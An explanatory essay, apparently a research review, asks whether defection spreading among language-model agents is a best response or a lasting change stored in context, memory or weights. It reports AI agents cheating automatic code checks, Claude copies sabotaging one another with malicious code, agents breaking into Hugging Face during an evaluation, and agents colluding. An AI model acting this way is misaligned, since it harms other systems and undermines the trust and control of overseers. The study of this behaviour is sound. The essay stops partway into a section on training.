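# Best response or lasting change of disposition when defection spreads among AI agents

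## Two explanations for the same defection

Defection spreads among AI agents when one agent acts for its own gain at the others' expense and agents that had been cooperating then start to do the same. The agents here are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to choose actions as well as write text. In 2026 several research groups reported that defection had spread in this way, both in games and in teams of agents that write software. There are two possible explanations for why the later agents defected, and what the reports establish depends on which is correct. An agent that meets a defector may be choosing the response that works best for it against that defector, and may treat everyone else as it did before. Or the encounter may have made the agent more antisocial in general, in which case removing the defector will not undo the harm.

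The smallest case has two agents, A and B, and two rounds. In each round, both simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, then see each other's choice. In round 1, A defects and B cooperates. In round 2, B defects too. An observer with only this record knows that B switched to defecting after A defected, but not whether anything about B itself changed.

The appendix of *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript that shows the same turn to defection in a three-player game. An agent running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B makes a separate choice for each of the other two players. In the chat that opens round 1, all three promise to cooperate, but Player 1 then defects against both of the others. Before round 2, the Llama agent writes "Don't defect me again", and Player 1 answers "No promises". The Llama agent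 then defects against Player 1 but keeps cooperating with Player 2. A two-player game would have shown only the defection. One excerpt is weak evidence, though, and the Llama agent's cooperation with Player 2 may have been calculated as well, since Player 2 still had points to offer.

### The terms of the game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the choices of all the players. A payoff is what a result is worth to a player, and it need not be money or points. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the consequence of a game can be any relevant event, even a feeling of guilt, and all that matters in the theory is how the players value it. Experiments on language models usually state the payoffs as points in the instructions. Part of the dispute is whether those points are all that the model values.

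In a social dilemma, each player's individual interest conflicts with the group's. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for the social behaviour of language models, uses the game's standard payoffs: 3 points each when both players cooperate, 1 each when both defect, and 5 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. Cooperating serves both players, while defecting serves one at the other's expense. In any single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

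In a repeated game, the same players meet over many rounds and can see earlier moves, so each player's choice can affect what the other does next. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) explains that players therefore want to give each other a reason to cooperate, even though defection is the better choice in any single round.

An agent's best response is the action or strategy that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what it believes the others will do. A's defection in round 1 can change B's best response without changing B's values, because it changes what B expects A to do.

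Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed such beliefs as they formed in a small reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. They cut the written reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model which type of opponent it was facing and what it would play. Across 250 games, the model's belief tended to change before its action did. In one game, the opponent cooperated every time. The model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected from round 8 to the end of the thirty-round game. It had no example of defection to copy, and it had worked out that this opponent would never retaliate.

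### How a fixed rule produces the switch

A conditional strategy is a fixed rule that makes an agent's action depend on what others did. The most famous is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Suppose B follows tit-for-tat and A defects in round 1. B cooperates in round 1 and defects in round 2. If A cooperates in round 2, B cooperates again in round 3. An agent's disposition is its whole rule from situations to actions, across partners, games and times, so B's disposition stayed the same even though its action changed.

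A's defection may instead have changed B's disposition, so that B defects against anybody from round 2 onward. Round 2 looks the same under both explanations. The table below extends them to later rounds, assuming that A defects once and then cooperates. It also includes grim trigger, the rule of cooperating until the partner first defects and defecting against that partner from then on.

| What governs B | Round 1 (A defects) | Round 2 (A cooperates) | Round 3 (A cooperates) | First round with someone new |
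|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Grim trigger | cooperates | defects | defects | cooperates |
| A change in round 1 that makes B defect against everyone | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |

A third round is enough to identify a tit-for-tat player, because it returns to cooperation one round after A does. To tell whether B is playing grim trigger or has turned antisocial, B must be paired with another agent, because the two behave the same way in any further rounds with A.

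Real models follow these rules closely enough that the problem arises in practice. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play a set of games and measured how often each cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. Google's Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6% and 0.3% of the time. Affonso likens the Gemini pattern to grim trigger, but a perfect tit-for-tat player would also score zero after a defection, so these two percentages cannot distinguish the two rules. In B's position, either model would very probably defect in round 2 just by following its usual pattern.

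Other models would confuse the observer in other ways. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated about 2% of the time after cooperation and 1% after defection, so the observer could learn nothing about A from its defection in round 2. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). Yet in the transcript above, the same model opened with cooperation and then retaliated, so a model's behavior in one set-up is evidently a poor guide to its behavior in another. Affonso named the two moves with neutral letters, whereas the transcript's game calls them "cooperate" and "defect" and lets the players talk first.

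There is no agreement that B's switch is a fault. Jung and colleagues measure how far cooperation falls after a betrayal. They take an agent's rate of cooperation after rounds in which both players cooperated, and subtract its rate after rounds in which it cooperated and its partner defected. A perfect tit-for-tat player gets the maximum score of 1. A score near zero is considered bad, because such an agent keeps cooperating with a partner that exploits it. A researcher looking for contagion could treat the same fall in cooperation as a symptom of it.

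### Weights, context and written memory

To determine whether a change in B lasts, we need to know where it could be stored. A language-model agent's behavior depends on its weights, its context and, for some agents, written memory.

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set by training and determine how the model turns input text into output. Playing a game does not change them, but further training does, and the change affects every conversation with every copy of the retrained model. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models on programming tasks with an exploitable automatic check until the models learned to cheat it. They then had these models share work with agents that had received no such training.

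The context is the text the model receives when it acts: its instructions, the rules of the game, and the record of earlier moves. An agent without a memory file has no other record of round 1. Das and Dube showed their model only the ten latest rounds, so a defection in round 1 had dropped out of the context by round 12. After that, it could influence play only through the later moves it had provoked. A context reset, which restarts the model with the same weights but without the earlier text, removes the whole record at once.

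Small edits to the context can affect an agent's behavior as much as anything a partner does. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 faced a partner that defected once and cooperated in every round thereafter, and GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the experimenters told it that the other player can sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperation in round 3. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but the experiment still shows that what looks like an unforgiving character can change with a short piece of information, since the weights were the same in both versions.

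Written memory is the notes or files that an agent saves and a later session reads into its context. It lets a change outlast a context reset even though the weights stay fixed. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that agents pass to one another, and gave each agent in a small programming team a memory file. Near the end, the researchers warned the agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them one last turn to write. In one run, the agents had adopted the cause of protecting whales from a teammate who promoted it, and they recorded a whale-preservation project in their files. An agent that starts work from such a file has the cause in its context from the beginning. Deleting the file would prevent this, provided no other agent had copied it.

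"B has changed" can therefore mean that B will defect until its context ends, until a saved note is removed, or until someone retrains it. These cases call for very different remedies. In the reports of spread discussed next, the affected agents' weights did not change, so any lasting change had to be stored in text.

### The reports of spread

Chang and colleagues found that some of the models they tested gave more antisocial answers to questionnaires after playing social dilemmas. In May 2026 they coined the term "misalignment contagion" for misaligned behaviour that passes between models through interaction. In November, Vaid (2026) reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that most of the coding models tested cheated far more often after seeing a teammate's cheat pass the automatic check. Hu and colleagues found that cheating could persist along a chain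 of agents after the agent that first cheated had left.

Each of these results fits both explanations. A model that gives more antisocial answers after a game may have changed in character, or it may still be playing to win. An agent that copies a working cheat may have become more willing to break rules in general, or it may have learned that this particular check lets such code through, which is information about payoffs. The researchers are careful about this distinction, and Vaid, for example, leaves open whether a cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set produces lasting misalignment.

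Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an extreme case that can be read both ways. Three copies of the same Claude model were each told to move one program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and responded by disabling one another's accounts and running scripts that repeatedly found and killed the others' processes. Sabotage is arguably the best response for an agent that has been ordered to finish and believes it faces saboteurs. But some of the agents also deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's work, which goes well beyond self-defence and looks more like growing ruthlessness.

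How the fights ended gives some evidence about why the agents fought. With the newer model Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended peacefully, across various models, the agents recognised that they had conflicting orders and no hostile intent, apologised and cleaned up the damage, as one would expect if a mistaken belief about the others had driven the sabotage. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, so it is harder to dismiss the explanation that those agents were ruthless. Even in the runs with truces, the agents made peace with the same opponents, over the same program, within the same four hours. Nobody tested how an agent that had been in a fight would treat one it had never met.

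All evidence from inside the original encounter has that gap, because B's conduct toward A can't be separated from what A did and may do next. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which examines whether language-model agents adjust to their surroundings or follow fixed defaults, argues for testing them across systematically varied environments instead of inferring their policy from a single setting. For B, the variations that matter are a different partner, a different game and a later time. B's behavior also needs to be compared with that of a copy that never met A, since an agent like GPT-5 Nano would defect against a stranger whether or not it had met A.

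## When defecting back is the best response

B's defection in round 2 is evidence of a change in B only if an unchanged B would have acted differently. The simplest assumption is that an unchanged B tries to maximize its own points, regardless of A's. Its best response can then be calculated, and it differs from game to game.

### Three games played once

Chang and colleagues used three games in the experiment that led up to their questionnaires. The table gives a player's own payoff in each.

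| What the two players do | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 5 | 7 | 3 |

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve (cooperate) or drive straight (defect). In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag (cooperate), which they can catch only together, or a hare (defect), which either can catch alone.

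Suppose B is certain that A will defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so it should defect. B should also defect in the Stag Hunt, where it gets 2 points by defecting and 0 by cooperating. In Chicken, B gets 2 points by cooperating (swerving) and 0 by defecting (driving straight), so it should cooperate.

B is rarely certain what A will do, so let q be B's estimate of the probability that A will cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating earns B 4q on average, and defecting earns 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. Cooperating is better only if q is above 2/3. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) also describes cooperation in a Stag Hunt as the most rewarding outcome, but only for agents that expect others to cooperate.

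In Chicken, cooperating earns 6q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 4q, and defecting earns 7q, so cooperating is better if q is *below* 2/3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better for every value of q.

A's defection presumably lowers q. If B is only trying to maximize its points in a single round, a lower q should make it more likely to defect in the Stag Hunt and more likely to cooperate in Chicken, and should make no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If B instead defects more in Chicken after meeting a defector, the points from a single round cannot explain it.

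### What repetition changes

In a repeated game, an agent that defects now can lose points later, so cooperation can be a best response even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the current one.

The first case is a partner that plays grim trigger, which punishes a single defection permanently. If B always cooperates, it can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). If B defects, it gets 5 points at once and 1 point in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) gives 3 for cooperating and 5 − 4δ for defecting, so cooperation is a best response if δ is at least 1/2. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) gives the general formula for this threshold as the gain from defecting on a cooperator (here 5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoff for that defection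 and the payoff for mutual defection (5 − 1).

Tit-for-tat is easier to exploit because it forgives. If B defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it gets 5 points, then 0 while the partner retaliates, then 3 a round as before. Compared with steady cooperation, B gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, a loss it values at 3δ. Cooperation is a best response only if 3δ is at least 2, or δ is at least 2/3. Between 1/4 and 2/3, B does best by alternating between defection and cooperation, and below 1/4 it does best by defecting every time.

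Both thresholds assume a partner that is ready to cooperate. If A will always defect, B gains nothing by cooperating at any value of δ. So after A's opening defection, B's best response depends on what sort of player A is, and a single move is weak evidence of that.

Defection in a known last round can't be punished later, so a player that wants to maximize its points will defect in it. If both players expect this, neither can be rewarded for cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Economists call this backward induction. It assumes that both players reason this way. Against a tit-for-tat player in a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma, B does best to cooperate four times and then defect, which earns 17 points. Cooperating throughout would earn 15, and defecting throughout would earn 9. Chang and colleagues told their agents that each match lasted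 five rounds.

This unravelling doesn't happen in the Stag Hunt, because even in the last round, defecting on a cooperator would cut B's payoff from 4 to 3.

Repetition also weakens the prediction for Chicken. If B refuses to swerve, A may learn to give way. If A learns this after one crash, B loses 2 points once and then gets 7 instead of 2 in every later round, which is worthwhile if δ is above 2/7. So defecting back can be a best response even in Chicken, provided B has reason to think A will yield.

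### When the goal is to win

All of this assumes that B is trying to collect points. Chang and colleagues gave their agents a different goal, telling each one in the prompt that it was a competitive game player and that whoever had the highest score at the end would win. *Skill Issue* (2026), which examines whether models' skills carry over between languages, uses the same goal in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs, where the player with the higher total wins.

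With one opponent, winning means having the higher score, so only the margin between the two scores matters. When A cooperates, B ties by cooperating and gains a lead by defecting, of 5 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 5 in Chicken and 3 in the Stag Hunt. When A defects, B falls behind by those same amounts if it cooperates and ties if it defects. Defecting therefore improves B's margin in all three games, whatever A does. In Chicken, an agent trying to maximize its points should swerve when its opponent defects, but an agent trying to win should defect too. A stated goal of winning thus removes the one clear contrast between the games, and an agent that defects in all three may only be following its instructions.

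A third player complicates this, because B now has to finish ahead of two others. In the games of Chang and colleagues, an agent's score is the sum of its points from both pairings. Suppose that in a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma, A defects against B and C in round 1 while they cooperate with everyone. A then has 10 points, and B and C have 3 each. From then on, B and C defect against A but keep cooperating with each other, so each earns 4 points a round and A earns 2. After round 5, B and C have 19 points each and A has 18. If B and C had also defected against each other, A would have won by 18 points to 11.

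An agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model reasoned this way in a published Stag Hunt transcript. Player 1 hunted hare against both others in round 1 and took the lead by 6 points to 4. The gpt-oss agent then proposed an alliance to Player 2 and wrote that if Player 1 kept hunting hare, "we'll still out-score them together". It hunted hare against Player 1 and stag with Player 2, and after round 2 all three players had 10 points. The Llama agent in the transcript described earlier made the moves that are best by this calculation, but did not give its reasons.

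In the usual version of the prompt, players who tie for the highest score win together, so B and C can cooperate to the end. The Llama agent was playing a version with higher stakes, in which the winner gets a large monetary bonus, the player with the lowest score is to be shut down, and ties are broken arbitrarily. These rules give B a reason to betray C in the last round, which would leave B with 21 points, A with 18 and C with 16. But if C also betrays B, both finish on 17 and A wins.

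Defecting is a reliable way to win only against a single opponent. In three-player Chicken, B may even have to swerve to win. Suppose A again defects against both others in round 1, and C refuses to swerve for A in any later round. If B also refuses, B and C tie at 32 points and A gets 14. If B swerves for A once, B beats C with 34 points, and A gets 21. If B swerves in all four remaining rounds, A beats B 42 to 40.

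### A group that stays in defection after the defector leaves

In a Stag Hunt, defection can continue after the first defector has gone even if the remaining agents' dispositions have not changed.

Suppose A, B and C play repeatedly and each chooses one action per round towards both others. B and C follow the same fixed rule: expect the others to cooperate as often as they did in the last round, and choose the action with the higher expected points. Both start out optimistic enough to cooperate. In round 1, B and C hunt stag and A hunts hare. B and C have each now seen one of the other two cooperate, so each puts the probability of cooperation at 1/2, below the threshold of 2/3. At that probability, hunting stag would earn 2 points on average and hunting hare 2.5, so both hunt hare in round 2.

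Now A leaves. B last saw C hunt hare, and C last saw B hunt hare. Each expects the same again and hunts hare in round 3, which confirms the other's expectation, so both keep hunting hare indefinitely. If they switched together, each would get 4 points instead of 2, but an agent that switched alone would get 0. Both agents still follow the rules they had before they met A, but they now apply them to a different record.

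Game theorists call this situation a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) lists three for the Stag Hunt: both players hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each chooses at random, hunting stag with probability 2/3 under the payoffs used here. One defector can be enough to move a group from the better equilibrium, hunting stag, to the worse one, hunting hare, and the defector's departure does not bring the group back. A credible signal that lets B and C change course at the same moment would help. So would letting each agent choose separately for each partner, which kept the gpt-oss agent and Player 2 cooperating.

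The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has the same trap. Anwar and Georgalos point out that mutual defection is always one of its equilibria, and that the players' expectations of each other determine which one they reach. Defecting on strangers can also be an equilibrium in a community where partners keep changing, so even a test with new partners needs careful design. Chang and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by the economist Glenn Ellison as a forerunner of their work. It shows that the safer but worse strategy can spread very quickly in networks where players deal only with their neighbours. In the Stag Hunt above, hunting hare is the safer choice because it earns more when the partner is equally likely to hunt either animal.

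Groups of language models do slide into joint defection. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), three agents decided in each of ten rounds whether to pay 10 points into a shared pot, which was multiplied by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and split equally. Even at 2.9, a player gets back less than 9.7 of the 10 points it pays in, so keeping them always earns more. Contributions were higher when the multiplier was higher, but they fell from roughly 40–60% at the start, and by the late rounds the agents in a group mostly made the same uncooperative choice. The models are old (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large). An expectation trap isn't needed to explain the fall in contributions, because the payoffs reward keeping the points and the agents knew when the game would end. An observer who saw only the falling contributions could still take them for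 contagion.

### Conditional replies and optimal replies

Retaliation is always conditional on what the partner did, but it is optimal only if no other reply would have earned more.

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, but A defects in round 1 by mistake. In round 2, B retaliates while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap roles in round 3 and keep alternating. From round 2 onwards, B gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, when it could have had 3 every round by forgiving the first defection. Forgiving earns more whenever δ is above 2/3, by the same arithmetic as before.

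*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 refused to forgive a single defection. This was close to optimal, although it looks like a grudge. GPT-4 knew that the game had ten rounds, so by backward induction it should defect throughout. Its partner also kept cooperating regardless, so every further defection earned the top payoff. In a follow-up, the experimenters told GPT-4 beforehand that this partner would defect once and then always cooperate. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which was the best it could do. Reordering or relabelling the options made no difference. But the payoffs can't fully explain GPT-4's behaviour, because the remark about mistakes made it forgiving without changing them.

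*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found that models adapted to their partners' behavior, but not optimally. The models played 100 rounds against partners that cooperated with a fixed probability regardless of what the model did, so the best response was to defect every time. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became forgiving when the partner defected in fewer than about 30% of rounds, and so scored fewer points than they could have. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time with every partner that ever defected, but almost always with one that never did, a pattern that fits grim trigger. Its cooperation with the partner that never defected is understandable, because a model that has never defected has no evidence that its partner wouldn't retaliate.

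#### Do models retaliate because it pays?

One way to find out is to change the incentives and see whether the behaviour changes too. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) did this in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, using the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above. They told the models to maximise their total score and gave them the probability that the match would end after each round. The models played against each other and against ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

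| Continuation probability | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

The two higher probabilities lie above both thresholds derived earlier, 1/2 and 2/3, and the lowest lies below both. At the lowest probability, Gemini's cooperation collapsed, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative there, even though cooperation was no longer the best strategy, and the other players eliminated it from the tournament, in which high scorers multiplied from one phase to the next. The researchers ran each tournament only once, but a gap between 2% and 96% is hard to attribute to chance.

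*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. An agent that merely copies its partner would still answer defection with defection in this game. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in every round, even with partners scripted to exploit them. Their predecessors from 2024 and early 2025 cooperated only about 60% of the time, and GPT-4o explained one of its defections by saying that both players had defected in the round before. There was only one run per model in each condition, but the result suggests that current models check whether retaliation makes sense before they retaliate.

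Older models often used a strategy without checking whether it suited the game. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test with flipped payoffs, where mutual defection gave both players shorter prison sentences than mutual cooperation, and defecting was better whatever the partner did. GPT-4o still opened with cooperation 65% of the time when it reasoned first, and Mistral Nemo did so 85% of the time. Both had identified the game as a Prisoner's Dilemma and chosen tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating.

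Some agents also don't make the highest-scoring move in the last round. In the twenty-round Prisoner's Dilemma of de Melo and colleagues, a final defection against a cooperator earned 7 points instead of 5. When the partner had been generous, GPT-5.2 always took the extra points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Gemini 3 always cooperated if its partner had a good reputation. Affonso found a similar split in ten-round games, where Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from above 54% in round 9 to zero. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, or may just not tend to reason backwards from the end. Either way, anyone who calculates a best response from points alone will mispredict what these models do.

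#### Do models retaliate against the right partners?

Current models react strongly to how a partner behaves. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, the three newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. The extortionate partners cooperated just often enough to keep the other player interested, while making sure they earned at least as much as that player. Claude and Gemini both described their replies as tit-for-tat, with a return to cooperation if the partner cooperated again. Over a long game, a player earns the most against a standard extortionist by giving in and cooperating, but the models mostly defected. They may have been punishing the partner, or reasonably judging that twenty rounds were too few for giving in to earn them more.

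Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, changed the opponent's strategy mid-game and found that models adjusted within a few rounds. Retaliation that fades when the partner becomes more cooperative is expected from a conditional strategy and hard to explain as a general turn towards antisocial behaviour.

GPT-5.2 behaves much the same way against people. Anwar and Georgalos had 180 participants play against it in games with a continuation probability of 0.8. Tit-for-tat was the strategy that best described GPT-5.2 in every version of the experiment. It almost always opened with cooperation and rarely defected first, but once a person had defected, it punished for longer than people do. The longer punishment may well have been the best response in the version without chat, where the researchers estimate that 40% of participants were unconditional defectors.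 A person who defects unprovoked is more likely than average to be one of them.

Das and Dube show how retaliation can go wrong when the model misjudges its partner. Their small reasoning model often played against tit-for-tat, and the two sometimes fell into a run of mutual defections. With each defection, the model became more likely to decide that its partner would always defect, and so it defected again. The mistake is natural from the record alone, because after ten rounds of mutual defection, the history shown to the model looks the same whether the partner is retaliating or would defect regardless. But in 95% of the rounds against tit-for-tat where the model ended with the wrong answer, it had held the right one earlier in its reasoning.

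An agent can try to end mutual defection by cooperating twice to test its partner. With the payoffs used here and a continuation probability of 0.9, the agent loses 1.9 points if the partner always defects. If the partner is playing tit-for-tat, the test restores cooperation and the agent gains 17 points. The test is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the partner is playing tit-for-tat is just over one in ten. An agent that never tries it can seem to have become lastingly disposed to defect, even though its only error is a mistaken belief about one opponent.

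## What a lasting change would be and where a model could store it

Whether meeting A has changed B depends on what counts as part of B rather than part of its circumstances. This distinction is hard to make for a language model, because the record of A's defection is a text that B reads and may also be the only trace the experience has left.

### Same inputs, different output

Let π(a | g, p, h) be the probability that an agent takes action a in game g, against partner p, after history h with that partner. The function π is the agent's disposition, and g, p and h are its inputs. Machine-learning researchers call such a function a policy. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a mapping from each state of a game to a probability for every available action.

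When B answers A's defection with a best response, π stays the same and only its inputs change, because the history h now shows a defection. A lasting change is a change in π itself, so that B and an unexposed copy give different probabilities for the same g, p and h. Suppose the copy cooperates with strangers 90% of the time in the first round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If B also does so 90% of the time after meeting A, this test shows no change in B, however long B punished A. If B cooperates only 40% of the time, the carry-over is 50 percentage points.

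This definition works only because h leaves out everything that happened with other partners. If h included B's whole past, an exposed agent could never face the same inputs as an unexposed one, and no experience could count as changing anything. For example, an agent might always follow the rule "cooperate until somebody defects on me, then defect against everybody". This rule, which takes the agent's whole past as input, never changes. But once somebody has defected on the agent, it defects against the next stranger, just as an agent that had turned antisocial would, so the definition counts the agent as changed.

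Two researchers could agree on every result of an experiment with a language model and still disagree about whether the agent changed, because they could define the agent differently. If the agent is the model alone, only training can change its disposition. While the weights stay fixed, the model computes the same function from text to actions, and everything a game adds to the context is input. One can equally define the agent as the model together with its context, in which case a record of betrayals added to the context changes the agent.

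They can avoid this by stating the level at which they claim a change. According to Anthropic's work on multi-agent systems, agents differ only in their context, their scaffolding (the software around the model) and the underlying model. Only the part of the scaffolding that saves text matters here. Let c be the context left over from earlier games, m the agent's saved notes and w its weights, with a subscript 1 for the version that exposure produced and 0 for the unexposed version. Each claim compares an agent with the unexposed one (c₀, m₀, w₀) in the same new situation.

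| Level of the claim | Agent to test | What carries the change | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | c₁, m₀, w₀ | The record of moves, messages and rewards | A context reset, or the loss of the record as the context fills up |
| Written memory | c₀, m₁, w₀ | Notes, or instructions the agent has rewritten | Deleting or correcting every copy |
| Weights | c₀, m₀, w₁ | Training | Restoring the earlier weights, or further training |

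The levels can also interact. Training may leave a tendency that appears only when the context contains a certain cue, and a test without that cue would miss it.

### The running context

An agent's behavior can gradually change in two ways as its context grows, even if no other agent defects. The system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, stays the same length while the record below it grows, so an instruction to cooperate may have less influence in round 50 than in round 1. The agent's persona, the character it presents, may also drift because its own earlier replies become part of the text it continues from. An experimenter who compares B after fifty rounds with a freshly started copy could therefore mistake the effects of a long conversation for the effects of A's behavior. It would be better to compare B with a copy that has an equally long but uneventful record.

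*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents drifted from their assigned roles. Eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some assigned to push it up and the rest to push it down. A proposal that moved the number the wrong way, or left it unchanged, counted as a violation. Violations became more common over the rounds for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and for a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and they were most frequent in lopsided groups, such as one agent against seven. The time since the agents got their instructions can't be the whole explanation, because an outnumbered agent also sees its proposals fail and reads the majority's arguments. When the researchers trained the Qwen model to keep to its role, violations stayed low in all six rounds.

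The alignment tipping process of the title is a switch from following rules to breaking them, which happens after deployment as an agent learns that breaking them brings more reward. The weights stay fixed throughout, although Han and colleagues call the agents "self-evolving". After each round, the software adds the agents' decisions and rewards to a history and puts that history into the next prompt, so any change is in the context.

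In the experiment on how rule-breaking spreads, eight copies of a Qwen model each decided whether to collude, and all of them saw the results. In one version, collusion succeeded if at least four agents joined. Each colluder's capital was multiplied by 1.2 if collusion succeeded and by 0.8 if it failed. Other agents' capital didn't change. The untrained model colluded 76.8% of the time. One method of training against collusion reduced this to 57.1%, and another reduced it to 35.7%. The sample was probably small, because all three percentages are consistent with 56 decisions, one for each of eight agents in seven scenarios.

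The protection did not last. Over three rounds, collusion increased when success required two or four colluders. When success required six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often to near zero.

A best response explains both directions. Suppose success requires four colluders, and let s be an agent's estimate of the probability that at least three of the other seven will collude. Colluding multiplies its capital by 1.2s + 0.8(1 − s) on average, which is better than staying out if s is above 1/2. If each of the others independently colludes 35.7% of the time, s is about 48%, so staying out is slightly better. But in one published run with the model that colluded least after training, five of the eight agents happened to collude in round 1. An agent that expected the same again should then join. Seven colluded in round 2, and all eight did in round 3. Han and colleagues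 call joining "the rational choice" for an agent that expects others to follow. Without the history, each agent would be in the same position as in round 1.

Their other main experiment is harder to explain by payoffs. Models solved easy mathematics problems, which didn't require a coding tool, and then hard ones, which often did. Using the tool cost 0.5 units, and a correct answer to a hard problem earned 5, so the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. One trained model used it on 57.3% of hard problems at the start, and on 17.2% after the most exposure to easy ones. Its accuracy on the hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. If the missing tool calls caused that whole fall, each one saved 0.5 units and lost about 1.75. This estimate is rough because accuracy fluctuated as exposure increased. Still, the model seems to have carried a habit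 of skipping the tool from easy problems, where it saved units, to hard ones, where it lost them, without any change in the weights.

Changes in an agent's context can have serious consequences, even though a reset would remove the changes themselves. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, discusses an attack in which OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were. Anderson argues that when one instance goes wrong because of its context, others are likely to follow, even if none has a harmful goal that persists across contexts. He adds that agents probably found the message board they shared only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may have encouraged an existing tendency.

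### Notes and rewritten instructions

An agent that works for a long time eventually fills its context. The software may then compact the context by replacing older text with a summary. In a summary, as in a saved note, the wording determines what carries over. After the same game, B could write "A defected in round 1" or "Other agents can't be trusted." The first is a fact about A and should have little effect on how B treats anyone else, while the second applies to every future partner.

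Some agents can also edit the instructions they load at the start of each session. A lesson saved there may influence the agent more than the same sentence in a diary, because the agent reads it as an order in the next session. This influence can continue without further defection.

Finding the text to delete can be difficult. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 kept notes while running a simulated vending-machine business. The model rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, including two named "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". It did better at a lower reasoning setting. Andon Labs, the company that runs the test, suspects this was because the model filled its context less often and so lost less to compaction. To remove one bad lesson from such an agent, a researcher would have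 to check every note and the latest summary.

Deleting the text also won't solve the problem if the agents would write it again. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Anderson, OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set up another. The board helped them coordinate, but their tendency to create one must have come from something else, perhaps their training, their task or both.

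### How training turns a best response into a disposition

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely. Because the tendency is in the weights, it appears even when the context is empty and the model has no notes from the games in which it earned the reward.

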